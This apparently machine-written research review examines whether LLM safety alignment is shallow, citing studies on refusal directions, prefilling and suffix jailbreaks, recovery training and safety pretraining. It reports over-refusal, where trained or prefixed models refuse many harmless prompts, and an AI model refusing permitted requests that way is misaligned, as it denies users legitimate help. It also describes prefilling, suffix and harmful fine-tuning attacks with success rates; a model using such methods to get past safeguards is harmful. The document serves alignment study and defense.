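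In supervised fine-tuning, each training step pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, this factor is 0.95. If it gives a word later in the refusal a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01, and training changes almost nothing. The base model seems able to continue a refusal that has been started for it, since forcing Llama-2-7B to begin with a refusal phrase cut its harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

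Lyu and colleagues prove a theorem along these lines for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, though not for RLHF. It assumes that certain derivatives stay bounded, and it restricts the learning rate to limit how far the weights can move in total from the base model. The result depends largely on the second condition, since small enough changes to the weights leave the predictions nearly unchanged everywhere.

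The near-certainty that the theorem requires doesn't hold in Lyu and colleagues' data. They measured next-token probabilities in base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on refusals and harmful answers to 256 requests. The average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off around 0.5, and they accept that this supports only a softer version of their assumption. With ε at 0.5, their upper bound on how strongly the late predictions respond to training exceeds the largest possible response, so it adds no constraint.

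A push of 0.5 per token also adds up over a long refusal. Qi and colleagues' example of a refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat is 325 tokens long. If the first five tokens had a push of 0.95 each and the other 320 had a push of 0.5 each, the early tokens would contribute less than 5 in total and the later ones 160. Pushes from different tokens can partly cancel, so these sums don't measure the net effect on the weights, but they make it hard to believe that the later tokens contribute almost nothing.

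A shortage of refusals that begin late doesn't fully explain why an aligned model diverges less from its base at later tokens, since Lin and colleagues found this pattern in answers that were mostly harmless. An explanation based on how predictable each token is fits the evidence better than one based on its position. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and its divergence from the base model rose at later positions. If lateness alone weakened the training signal, so few examples should have had little effect. On Lyu and colleagues' account they should work well, because a refusal is hard to predict at that point.

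Qi and colleagues measured gradients while undoing a model's safety training. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the gradients were largest at the first few tokens. This also fits the predictability account, since the compliant opening is the least probable part of a harmful answer under an aligned model. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for the original training of a model like Llama-2-Chat.

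*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess a request, commit to a decision and only then reply. Its divergence from the untrained version spreads across the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision and fades afterwards. The largest change therefore seems to come at the tokens that determine what kind of answer the model gives, which in an ordinary chat model are the first few.

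### What the base model already contains

Researchers can't tell from output probabilities whether safety training builds something new inside the model or uses something already there, so they look at activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it reads. A direction is a fixed pattern in those numbers that can be strongly or weakly present for a given text.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction in each of 13 chat models that largely controls whether the model refuses. They then looked for the same direction in the base versions of four of the models, using 128 harmful and harmless instructions, and found it to a similar degree. A base model thus already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones much as its chat version does. The researchers caution that they don't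 know what the direction means. It may represent harm or danger, in which case training could have supplied the link from recognising danger to refusing.

In published tests, refusal directions transfer more reliably from chat models to base models than the other way. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that a direction from the chat model can both cause and prevent refusals in the base model, for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested the opposite transfer on several models, including those two, and found that the base model's direction generally fails to control refusal in the tuned versions. It concludes that post-training changes the refusal direction.

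*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B are highly consistent across prompts, so unstable measurements probably didn't cause that failure, at least in that model. It seems more likely that training keeps what the base model had and adds to it. A tuned model may also have more than one way to refuse, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies four distinct directions that produce refusals in different styles.

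A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* raised doubts about the pretraining data of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, so it is uncertain how much of an aligned model's refusal behavior was already present in its base model. The post's results for LLaMA 1 7B, which has older pretraining data, don't follow the pattern of the other two. The evidence partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. Models appear to learn to recognize harm in pretraining, but the mechanism that turns recognition into refusal seems at least partly added by alignment.

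Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They kept all the internal layers of a base Llama 2 model fixed and retrained only the output layer, which converts the final activations into a score for each token. The training target was the Chat model's own predictions. Anything the modified model gains must come from choosing different words on the basis of the same internal processing, and Chen and colleagues call that gain superficial knowledge. They tested the 7B versions on harmful requests, school mathematics problems and questions that invite common misconceptions:

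| Version of Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers (AdvBench) | Correct answers (GSM8K) | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| With URIAL | 7% | 4.9% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's data | 84% | 5.8% | 42% |
| With retrained output layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

The new output layer fully matched the Chat model on plain harmful requests. It recovered less of the improvement in other areas, averaging 58% in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness across the 7B and 13B models. By this standard, refusal is the most superficial part of alignment, and the hypothesis holds better for safety than for reasoning.

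The table also compares URIAL with LIMA's data on the same base model and requests, and URIAL is far safer. The 13B results are similar, at 5% for URIAL and 82% for LIMA's data. LIMA's data made the 7B model more harmful than the base model, probably because fine-tuning taught it to answer whatever it is asked.

"Superficial" here refers to where the change sits in the network, and the change is not small. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, and it was trained on the predictions of a Chat model that had already been through Meta's full safety training. Its safety was also tested only on plain requests. DistilLlama2-7B, which was trained on the same Chat model's answers, did just as well on plain requests but was jailbroken within 100 steps of a suffix search. A retrained output layer might be just as vulnerable.

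Chen and colleagues also measured divergence by token position on 100 test samples. Retraining the output layer brought the gap between base and Chat models close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, but not after that. So the large early differences are easy to reproduce, while the smaller later ones depend on changes deeper in the network.

### Small differences at later tokens

Those later differences can be small and still make an answer wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the models add up a bakery bill of $204, $160 and $330. The model with the retrained output layer sets up the problem properly but gives the total as $894, while the Chat model correctly gives $694. The answers differ by a single digit near the end, which would be only one token among dozens in a count of shifted positions.

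Safety could depend on equally rare events. Suppose the aligned model has a 2% chance of breaking off to refuse at each position in a harmful answer, while the base model has a 0.01% chance. The divergence at each position would be only about 0.09, compared with 1.54 in the earlier example. Yet over 100 tokens the aligned model would break off about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A model with low divergence late in the answer could therefore recover nearly always or never. The published curves average over many requests, which makes these rare events even harder to see.

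Llama-2-7B-Chat, at least, behaves somewhere between these extremes. Its ASR levels off near 57% as the fixed harmful opening gets longer, even though its predictions for later tokens are close to the base model's. Alignment may not explain all of the shortfall from 100%, because the base model doesn't always produce a usable harmful answer either.

Bach and colleagues found more direct evidence that the late differences carry information about safety. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating, they lowered the score of each token the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the two models, which exaggerated whatever alignment had changed. The success rate of attacks using a short harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on general benchmarks mostly stayed within a point or two. This could only work if the two models still differed after such an opening, so the aligned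 model is evidently still biased towards safety at that stage, though often too weakly to change the answer without help.

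## What happens when the opening words are fixed in advance

Papers on jailbreaks usually present prefilling as an attack, but it is also a useful experiment. When a researcher writes the opening of the model's response, the result depends only on how the model continues, not on how likely it was to begin that way.

A researcher can start a base model's answer with a refusal and see whether the model keeps refusing, or start an aligned model's answer with harmful text and see whether it recovers. If safety training changed only the opening words, the first test would make the base model as safe as the aligned one, and the second would make the aligned model as harmful as the base model. In the published tests, the base model does become nearly as safe as the aligned one. The aligned model becomes far more harmful, but it may keep some resistance.

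### A refusal opening on a base model

Qi and colleagues gave the 330 instructions in HEx-PHI to the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and began every answer with one of five refusal phrases. The table shows the harmfulness rates with no fixed opening and with three of the phrases.

| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
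| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the other two phrases, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 16.4% and 5.4% of requests, and Gemma-7B to 8.7% and 2.7%. With the best phrase, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to about seven of the 330 requests, compared with none for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Base Gemma's rate with that phrase was slightly below the 2.1% that Gemma's official tuned version scored with no fixed opening.

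The longer apology works much better than the short one, probably because an apology alone can lead to many things besides a refusal. People also apologise for a delay or a long explanation and then give the explanation. Adding "but I cannot" rules out most of those continuations.

Qi and colleagues conclude that alignment training can take a shortcut by making a few refusing openings more probable and relying on the base model's existing habits for the rest of the answer. The rates support this, though they are probably a little low, because the researchers counted only answers that GPT-4 gave its worst score. This leaves out answers that apologise and then help to some extent.

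The experiment can't show whether a base model would refuse the right requests on its own, because the researchers supplied the refusal and knew every request was harmful. If an operator fixed the same opening for all users, the model might also refuse to help with recipes and homework.

### Openings that differ only in punctuation and spacing

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about mathematics, but one safety experiment tests fixed openings on both harmful and harmless requests. It used base Olmo-3-7B, an open model with public training data, and the full version of XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. The model received each prompt with plain labels for the user and the assistant, and generated eight answers. WildGuard, a safety classifier, then labelled every answer separately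 for refusal and for harm.

| Fixed opening | Refusals, unsafe prompts | Refusals, safe prompts | Harmful answers, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| An apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| A word of agreement | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |
| A filler word after a space | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| The same filler word after a full stop and a blank line | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

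With the apology, the model refused nearly everything, including 89.1% of the safe prompts, up from 5.5%. WildGuard classified the fixed opening along with the rest of the answer, so the apology may have led it to label some answers as refusals, but this is unlikely to explain so large a rise. A refusing opening evidently makes a base model refuse safe and unsafe prompts alike. With no fixed opening, the model was already fairly selective, refusing unsafe prompts about ten times as often as safe ones.

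The two filler-word openings use the same word and comma, and differ only in what comes before the word. Harmful answers fell from 42.4% to 0.2% with the full stop and blank line, and refusals of safe prompts also fell. When the model didn't refuse an unsafe prompt, WildGuard labelled 69% of its answers as harmful without the full stop and blank line, but only 1% with them.

Wang and colleagues trace this difference to the training data. Olmo-3-7B's late pretraining data included many synthetic reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem before answering, and 83% of these traces open with the filler word. After a blank line, the model tends to continue in the same way, generating text about what the user is asking, and sometimes a note that the request is illegal, before the reply. These answers average about 600 tokens, compared with about 140 for the other version, which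 goes directly into instructions in the researchers' harmful example.

The explanation has better support in mathematics than in safety. On a standard set of competition problems, fixing the filler word after the blank line raised the base model's accuracy from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers then replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a smaller training mix and repeated that stage of training. With "chicken" as the opening word, the resulting model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited mix. For refusal, the evidence for a link to training data is a correlation between the model's internal states while answering and its states while reading different kinds of document.

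The safer opening also doesn't help every model. On two Qwen3 base models, the filler word after a blank line made the models refuse unsafe prompts less often. An opening's effect apparently depends on the model's training data, so an operator needs to test it again on each new model.

On the whole, these results favour the superficial alignment hypothesis. With the same weights, the model gave harmful answers to between almost none and more than half of the unsafe prompts, depending on a few opening tokens. This fits the idea that a model learns several ways of responding in pretraining and that a small intervention can select among them. But Olmo-3-7B is a favourable case, because its training data contain both refusals and long deliberations. A fixed opening can only select behaviour that the model has learned, and a base model from before ChatGPT would have been trained on fewer texts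 of either kind.

### A harmful opening on an aligned model

For the opposite test, Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first tokens of a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI instruction and let it write the rest. The openings came from the same jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answers they used to measure divergence, so each was the start of an answer to that specific request. They left out the system message because doing so generally raises the ASR.

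| Harmful tokens in place | ASR | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | – |
| 10 | 51.5% | 9.4 points |
| 20 | 56.1% | 4.6 points |
| 40 | 57.0% | 0.9 points |

With no tokens fixed in advance, the rate is close to zero. Five tokens (perhaps four words) produce about three-quarters of the effect of forty. Shallow safety alignment predicts this pattern. Most of the protection lies in the opening, and once someone else has written it, the length of the harmful text matters fairly little. Bach and colleagues' figure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a short harmful opening, 47.5%, falls in the same range, so the result isn't peculiar to Llama 2.

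If the protection came entirely from the opening words, though, fixing a harmful opening should raise the rate to that of the base model. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions without any attack, which is 11.6 points above the aligned model's highest rate. The two rates come from different conditions, so the gap does not reliably measure how much safety survives a harmful opening. The base model generated its own openings, some of which presumably led to rambling or a refusal.

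The right comparison is with the base model's rate when it has the same forty tokens in place. If that rate is q, then the share of harmful answers that alignment still prevents is

remaining protection = 1 − 57.0% / q.

If q were 68.6%, alignment would still prevent 17% of the harmful answers that the base model would give. It would prevent 37% if q were 90% and none if q were 57%. A harmful opening leaves a base model less room to ramble, so q is probably above 68.6%, which would mean more protection survives than the simple gap suggests. But the openings are in another model's style, and a 7B model may continue them too clumsily to earn the worst score from GPT-4, which would lower q.

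Models can also recover from a bad opening without safety training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, base Olmo-3-7B refused 17.7% of unsafe prompts even after starting its response with a word of agreement. Some of Llama-2-7B-Chat's resistance may also have come from its base model, although a word of agreement encourages compliance much less than forty tokens of harmful text.

The average also doesn't show whether an attacker would benefit from repeating a request. An ASR of 57% could mean that the model has a 57% chance of continuing harmfully on every request, or that it always continues harmfully on 57% of requests and never on the others. In the first case, five independent attempts would get at least one harmful answer 98.5% of the time (1 − 0.43⁵). In the second, further attempts at the same request would make no difference.

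*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that prefilling is consistently effective against all major open-weight models. A closed model is exposed only if its provider accepts prefilled answers. Anthropic doesn't accept them for its newer Claude models, according to Agno's release note.

### Revising the whole answer at once

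A model that writes from left to right has to continue from whatever opening it is given. A method that adjusts every position of the answer together might depend less on the first few words. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a method, SEA (simple energy adaptation), and tested it under prefilling.

SEA starts from a known result about RLHF. If training worked perfectly, the finished model would give an answer y to a request x with probability

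π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( α · r(x, y) ),

where π_ref is the model before RLHF, r is the reward model's score and α sets how much the score counts. RLHF changes the weights to approach this distribution. SEA leaves the weights alone and searches for an answer that is probable under it. The search begins with an ordinary answer from the model, stored as a table of scores for every token at every position, and repeatedly applies the step

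y ← y + η ∇_y [ log π_ref(y | x) + α · r(x, y) ] + noise,

where η is the step size. The gradient indicates how to change the scores so that the answer becomes both more natural and better liked by the reward model. After a few dozen steps, SEA converts the scores back into text.

Unlike in-context alignment, SEA works on the answer instead of the prompt and starts afresh for each request. Its safety still depends on preference training, because it relies on a separate 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data. Its success would therefore be weak evidence on whether alignment is superficial. SEA is also slow, averaging about nine seconds per answer for an 8B model on two high-end graphics processors.

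Yuan and colleagues tested two versions of LLaMA-3.2-1B on 50 AdvBench requests, with harmful openings of three lengths. The version they label "Base" had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The other, Meta's Instruct version, had preference training for safety. For comparison, they used best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

The ASR for best-of-N rose as the harmful opening got longer, more steeply for the Instruct version. The fine-tuned version had less room to get worse, since its harmfulness rate was already 65.96% without an attack, or 43.65% with the best of 32 answers. With SEA, the Instruct version's ASR was 0% at all three lengths. Yuan and colleagues report that SEA outperformed best-of-32 by 85.96% for the fine-tuned version with seven harmful tokens in place. Their other comparisons of this kind are relative. If this one is too,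 SEA's ASR was at most about 14%, because the rate for best-of-32 can't exceed 100%.

Best-of-N's high failure rate suggests that on some requests the model almost never recovers from a harmful opening, however many answers it generates. If each answer to a request independently had a 57% chance of being harmful, the chance that all 32 were harmful would be less than one in ten million, and the reward model would nearly always have a safe answer to choose. For all 32 to be harmful even half of the time, each would need about a 98% chance of being harmful. This is only an indication, because the reward model may also have passed over some safe answers, and a 1B model may not behave like Llama-2-7B-Chat.

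SEA's own results call for caution, partly because they come from only 50 requests, so an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. SEA also has the model rewrite its answer at the end to complete unfinished sentences and remove repetition. If that rewrite begins without the harmful opening, a safety-trained model has another chance to refuse.

Yuan and colleagues tested SEA's components without isolating the effect of rewriting, but one test suggests that something besides the reward matters. Without reward guidance, and with a single starting answer, SEA reduced the fine-tuned model's harmfulness rate on plain requests from 65.96% to 31.15%. Yuan and colleagues credit the random exploration during the search. But random exploration wouldn't obviously favour safe answers, and it could have lowered the rate by producing text too garbled to be harmful.

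Even if SEA works as well as reported, it can't protect a model from people who run the model themselves, because they can leave SEA out, just as they can delete URIAL's prompt.

### What to expect from URIAL and LIMA

None of these studies tested a fixed harmful opening on a base model prompted with URIAL or on a model fine-tuned on LIMA's data, so what follows is a prediction from the shallow-alignment account.

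A URIAL prompt makes the model more likely to open with a refusal, which is often enough when a harmful request is made plainly. Prefilling replaces that refusal with a harmful opening. The model could still stop partway, but the prompt does little to encourage this because its single safety example declines from the start, and none of its examples show the assistant beginning badly and then correcting itself. The prompt remains in context at every token, so its description of a careful assistant could have some influence later in the answer. But the harmful opening is also in context, closer to the text being generated, and is evidence of a different kind of assistant.

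The Bayesian account of in-context examples gives a rough idea of how the prompt and a harmful opening would balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt makes the odds 99 to 1 that the model is continuing a transcript of a safe assistant, and that the opening is 1,000 times as likely to come from an unsafe one. After the opening, the odds are about 1 to 10, so the probability of a safe assistant has fallen from 99% to 9%. A stronger prompt would help, but a few more harmful tokens could cancel the benefit.

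Wang and colleagues' safety experiment comes closest to a direct test, since it used a transcript with speaker labels, the simplest form of in-context alignment. A word of agreement raised the rate of harmful answers from 27.3% to 56.5%. Their mathematics results also suggest that the start of an answer is hard to override later. Inserting the helpful filler word at the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it at the third to sixth lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. A reminder to be safe may likewise have little effect once a harmful answer has begun.

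For Llama-2-7B with URIAL, the expected ASR with a harmful opening is therefore close to q, the base model's rate with the same opening, and probably higher than the Chat version's rate. An operator might be able to reduce it by adding an example in which the assistant breaks off a bad answer and declines, since the other examples don't show this behaviour.

A 7B model fine-tuned on LIMA's data already gives harmful answers to most harmful requests, even without a jailbreak, so prefilling can't make it much less safe.

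A harmful opening could make a large difference to DistilLlama2-7B and Saferpaca-7B, which were fine-tuned on many refusals and rarely give harmful answers to plain requests. Unlike supervised fine-tuning on complete refusals, RLHF can penalise a model for continuing a harmful beginning, at least early in training. If those penalties gave Llama-2-7B-Chat its remaining resistance, DistilLlama2-7B should do worse than the Chat model's 42.1% with five harmful tokens in place. If the two models did equally well, and base Llama-2-7B with URIAL did too, the resistance would most likely come from pretraining. Safety training would then be even shallower than Qi and colleagues' results suggest.

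## Training safety into later tokens

If models are open to jailbreaks because safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, training that also changes later tokens should make jailbreaks less effective. Testing this prediction gives stronger evidence than comparing probabilities, because the test changes the supposed cause and measures the result. Qi and colleagues tested it by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse after a harmful answer has already begun.

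### Safety recovery examples

Each safety recovery example combines a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Qi and colleagues cut off the harmful answer after its first k tokens, partway through its instructions, and put the refusal directly after them. The loss covers only the refusal, so the harmful tokens serve as context and training does not make them more probable.

Half of the time, k is 0, which produces an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, k is a random number from 1 to 100, which produces the late refusals missing from ordinary alignment data.

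Qi and colleagues made 256 of these triplets. Training on refusals alone could make the model refuse everything, so they added harmless instructions from Alpaca, with answers that Llama-2-7B-Chat itself had written before the retraining. The full objective is to minimise

loss = α · E[ −log π(r | x, h_≤k) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ],

where x′ is a harmless instruction, y′ is the model's original answer to it, and α is 0.2. The first term makes a refusal more probable after a harmful beginning, and the second keeps the model's ordinary answers as they were.

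This is supervised fine-tuning on unusual data, without preference comparisons. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the finished Chat model because Meta has not published its training pipeline, so they could not add the examples during the base model's original alignment.

### Before and after

| Attack | Requests | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
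| 10 harmful tokens prefilled | HEx-PHI | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 harmful tokens prefilled | HEx-PHI | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many decoding settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Many decoding settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Every attack became less effective, as the shallow-alignment account predicts. General quality dropped only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

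The prefilling results are the most dramatic, but the training examples closely resemble the test. The results show that a model can learn to recover from a harmful opening. However, the training used openings of up to 100 tokens and the test stopped at 40, so the model was never tested on an opening longer than any in its training.

The suffix results are more informative because the training examples contained no suffixes. If a suffix worked only by producing a compliant opening, it should do no better than prefilling, which guarantees one. Suffixes did no better than prefilling on HEx-PHI before the retraining, but afterwards they succeeded on 18.4% of requests, about four times the rate for forty prefilled tokens.

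A likely reason is that the suffix stays in the context while the model writes the whole answer. Recovery training makes the model less likely to continue a harmful answer after a given request and opening, but a search against the retrained model can still find a suffix that raises that probability again. A model may also continue its own opening more readily than another model's, which could explain part of the gap. Shallowness probably explains much of the weakness to suffixes, but not all of it.

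The table also compares the retrained model only with the original, not with a model trained on 256 ordinary refusals. Some of the improvement against suffixes and repeated sampling could come simply from more training on refusals.

The result is encouraging for small datasets because the 256 triplets, about a quarter of LIMA's total, fixed a weakness that roughly 100,000 safety samples in Meta's RLHF stage had left open. But Llama-2-7B-Chat had already learned which requests to refuse and how, so it only had to learn to do so later in an answer. A base model would have to learn all of this at once, and the experiment does not show that 256 examples would be enough.

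### Adding preference data

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) measures how ASR falls as the amount of preference data grows. Its dataset, Egida, combines 2,949 harmful requests with 20 jailbreak styles to make 61,830 prompts. The experiments apply it to Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B, all of which their developers had already aligned.

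For each model, the researchers collected the prompts that drew unsafe answers. They paired each unsafe answer with a safe one from an unrelated model and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. They then tested it on topics and jailbreak styles absent from the training data.

The attack success rate fell by 10% to 30%. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the 7B Qwen model, which improved steadily as the data grew. The number of pairs mattered more than the variety of topics or attacks. Model family also mattered more than size, since with 1,000 pairs the 8B Llama model became safer than the 72B Qwen model. A model's earlier training therefore seems to limit how much safety a small dataset can add.

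None of this training was designed to make later tokens safer. The DPO loss does not favour changes that extend to later tokens over changes limited to the first few, and the tests used disguised requests, not prefilled answers. The models may have become better at recognising a disguised request before they start to answer. A lower ASR under adversarial prompts is therefore weak evidence of deeper alignment unless the model also resists attacks that prefill the start of its answer.

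### Starting in pretraining

Some researchers have moved safety training into pretraining, reasoning that later training only covers up what a model has already learned. This changes when the model learns about safety, which is separate from how far into an answer it stays safe.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain their context and risks. They turned the most harmful passages into dialogues that end in a refusal, and then into moral lessons. They also put a warning tag in unsafe passages, and a special decoding method can use this tag to steer the model away from harmful text.

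As a base model, SafeLM had an ASR of 11% on harmful prompts written as text to complete, compared with 44% for a model with standard pretraining. Safety fine-tuning brought both rates near zero. Fine-tuning the models on harmless mathematics problems then raised the standard model's ASR to 38.8%, but SafeLM's to only 8.4%.

Maini and colleagues also added the kinds of data one at a time and measured ASR after the same mathematics training:

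| Pretraining data | ASR |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the model slightly less safe, presumably because it had fewer examples of harm to learn from. The attack success rate was about 8% when warning tags were used in both pretraining and fine-tuning, compared with about 30% when they were used only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining.

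But safety learned early in training doesn't necessarily last through a whole answer. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) attacked SafeLM with prefilled answers and suffix searches, and both attacks often succeeded. They argue that a model can work out harmful answers from harmless data, and they built a small artificial world to demonstrate this.

In that world, 135-million-parameter models learn which drugs cause which effects. Naming a drug that causes a given injury counts as harmful, but describing a drug's side effects does not. Even with all the harmful statements removed from pretraining, prefilling attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time, because the model could use what it knew about side effects to name a drug that causes a given injury. Removing every mention of dangerous effects brought the success rate close to zero but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from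 73.46% to 53.89%.

Their remedy was to have the model check its own text at regular intervals. They split the pretraining documents into segments of up to about 100 words, used a small classifier to judge each one safe or unsafe, and inserted the verdict after the segment. The text ended after an unsafe verdict, so the model learned to stop there. Fine-tuning used the same format, with a verdict on the request before the answer began. In the artificial world, this reduced the prefilling ASR to 7.6% and kept accuracy at 75.0%.

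Li and colleagues then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens of web text. It resisted prefilling and suffix attacks better than both SafeLM and a model with standard pretraining. It also did better than a version that learned the verdicts only in fine-tuning. In a separate classification test, it caught 91.22% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.35% for that version, but raised slightly more false alarms.

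These checks reach later tokens, but they come at intervals, so the model could in principle write many harmful words before the next one. The prefilled openings were also only 20 characters long, perhaps five tokens, which is a mild test of whether safety holds later in a response.

The same study's fine-tuning data for a base model included recovery examples modelled on Qi and colleagues' triplets. The description suggests that the standard model was trained on them too. If so, they did not stop prefilling from often succeeding. This is weak evidence, because the model had only 1.7B parameters and the number of recovery examples is unstated, but it is a reason not to assume that the success with Llama-2-7B-Chat would carry over to a base model.

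The protection also weakens when other people fine-tune the model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the ASR was 7.0% if the provider mixed in some original training data and began every answer with the token that opens a verdict, and 79.5% without those two measures. Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised the ASR from zero to 20.75%. So a method meant to make safety deeper still relied partly on the provider setting the first token of the answer.

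### Keeping the decision early

By contrast, *ShallowDefend* argues that if the opening largely determines the rest of an answer, it is the best place for a defence, provided that the model makes an explicit decision there instead of giving a stock refusal. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a label showing whether it will comply or refuse, and then its reply.

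The researchers trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning on conversations that they had built to be harmful or harmless. In the simplest version, the reward for the last turn is

R = 1 if the label is right for the conversation and the reply is not empty, and 0 otherwise.

This needs no judge model, since the right label is known in advance. Without the condition on the reply, the model could earn the reward by writing only a label.

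The tests used attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. The table compares each model without a defence, with the new format supplied only by a prompt, and after training with this reward.

| Model | Version | Safe answers, five test sets | Safe answers, human attacks only | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No defence | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
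| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prompt only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Trained | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | No defence | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompt only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |

Much of the safety gain comes from the label. When the researchers trained a version without it but kept the assessment, safety fell on every test set. Against human attacks, that version did worse than the undefended model. In a second experiment, the researchers wrote the label themselves on 104 test conversations. With a label to refuse, even the untrained models were safe every time.

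A label to comply made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained models stayed far safer than those. If the protection came only from the decision whether to comply, both should have become equally unsafe. Training therefore also changed the reply, so this defence is deeper than its name suggests.

*ShallowDefend* also tested an attack that forces a refusal label and then prefills the start of a harmful reply. A few prefilled tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model lost its protection gradually, while the trained Qwen3 model did little better than the untrained one. The paper excludes this attack from its threat model, which allows users to write only their own messages. That restriction is reasonable for a hosted service that doesn't accept prefilled answers, but it leaves out anyone who runs an open model.

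Qi and colleagues have their own evidence that guarding the first few tokens can help. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples with a loss that resists changes to the opening. It multiplies the usual training signal for each token y_t by a weight

w_t = 2σ( −β_t · log[ π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π_aligned is the original Chat model, and β_t sets how strongly the loss protects position t. Suppose training has already made a token 7.4 times as probable as it was in the original model. With β_t at 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is about 0.04 and learning nearly stops. With β_t at 0.1, the value for all tokens after the fifth, it is 0.90.

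Fine-tuning with the constrained loss gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. Recovery training left the model vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, though often less so than before. The constrained loss protects a model only when its provider runs the fine-tuning, since anyone else can leave it out.

An early decision can stop an attacker who controls only the messages, but one who can write the start of the answer can bypass it, and then only safety at later tokens helps. Safety at later tokens may also work better against disguised requests, because a half-written answer can reveal a harmful purpose that the conversation concealed. In the human attacks, the trained models still gave unsafe answers in 41.5% and 24.8% of conversations, so the early assessment often missed that purpose.

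Neither study runs the same test on both approaches. Qi and colleagues attacked their model with single requests, and *ShallowDefend* leaves recovery training out of its comparison.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

After *ShallowDefend*'s training, Llama refused 51 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, up from 25, and Qwen3 refused 66, up from 18. On a second set of harmless prompts, Llama's refusal rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4% and Qwen3's from 15.6% to 56.8%. Refusals increased even though the training data contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations.

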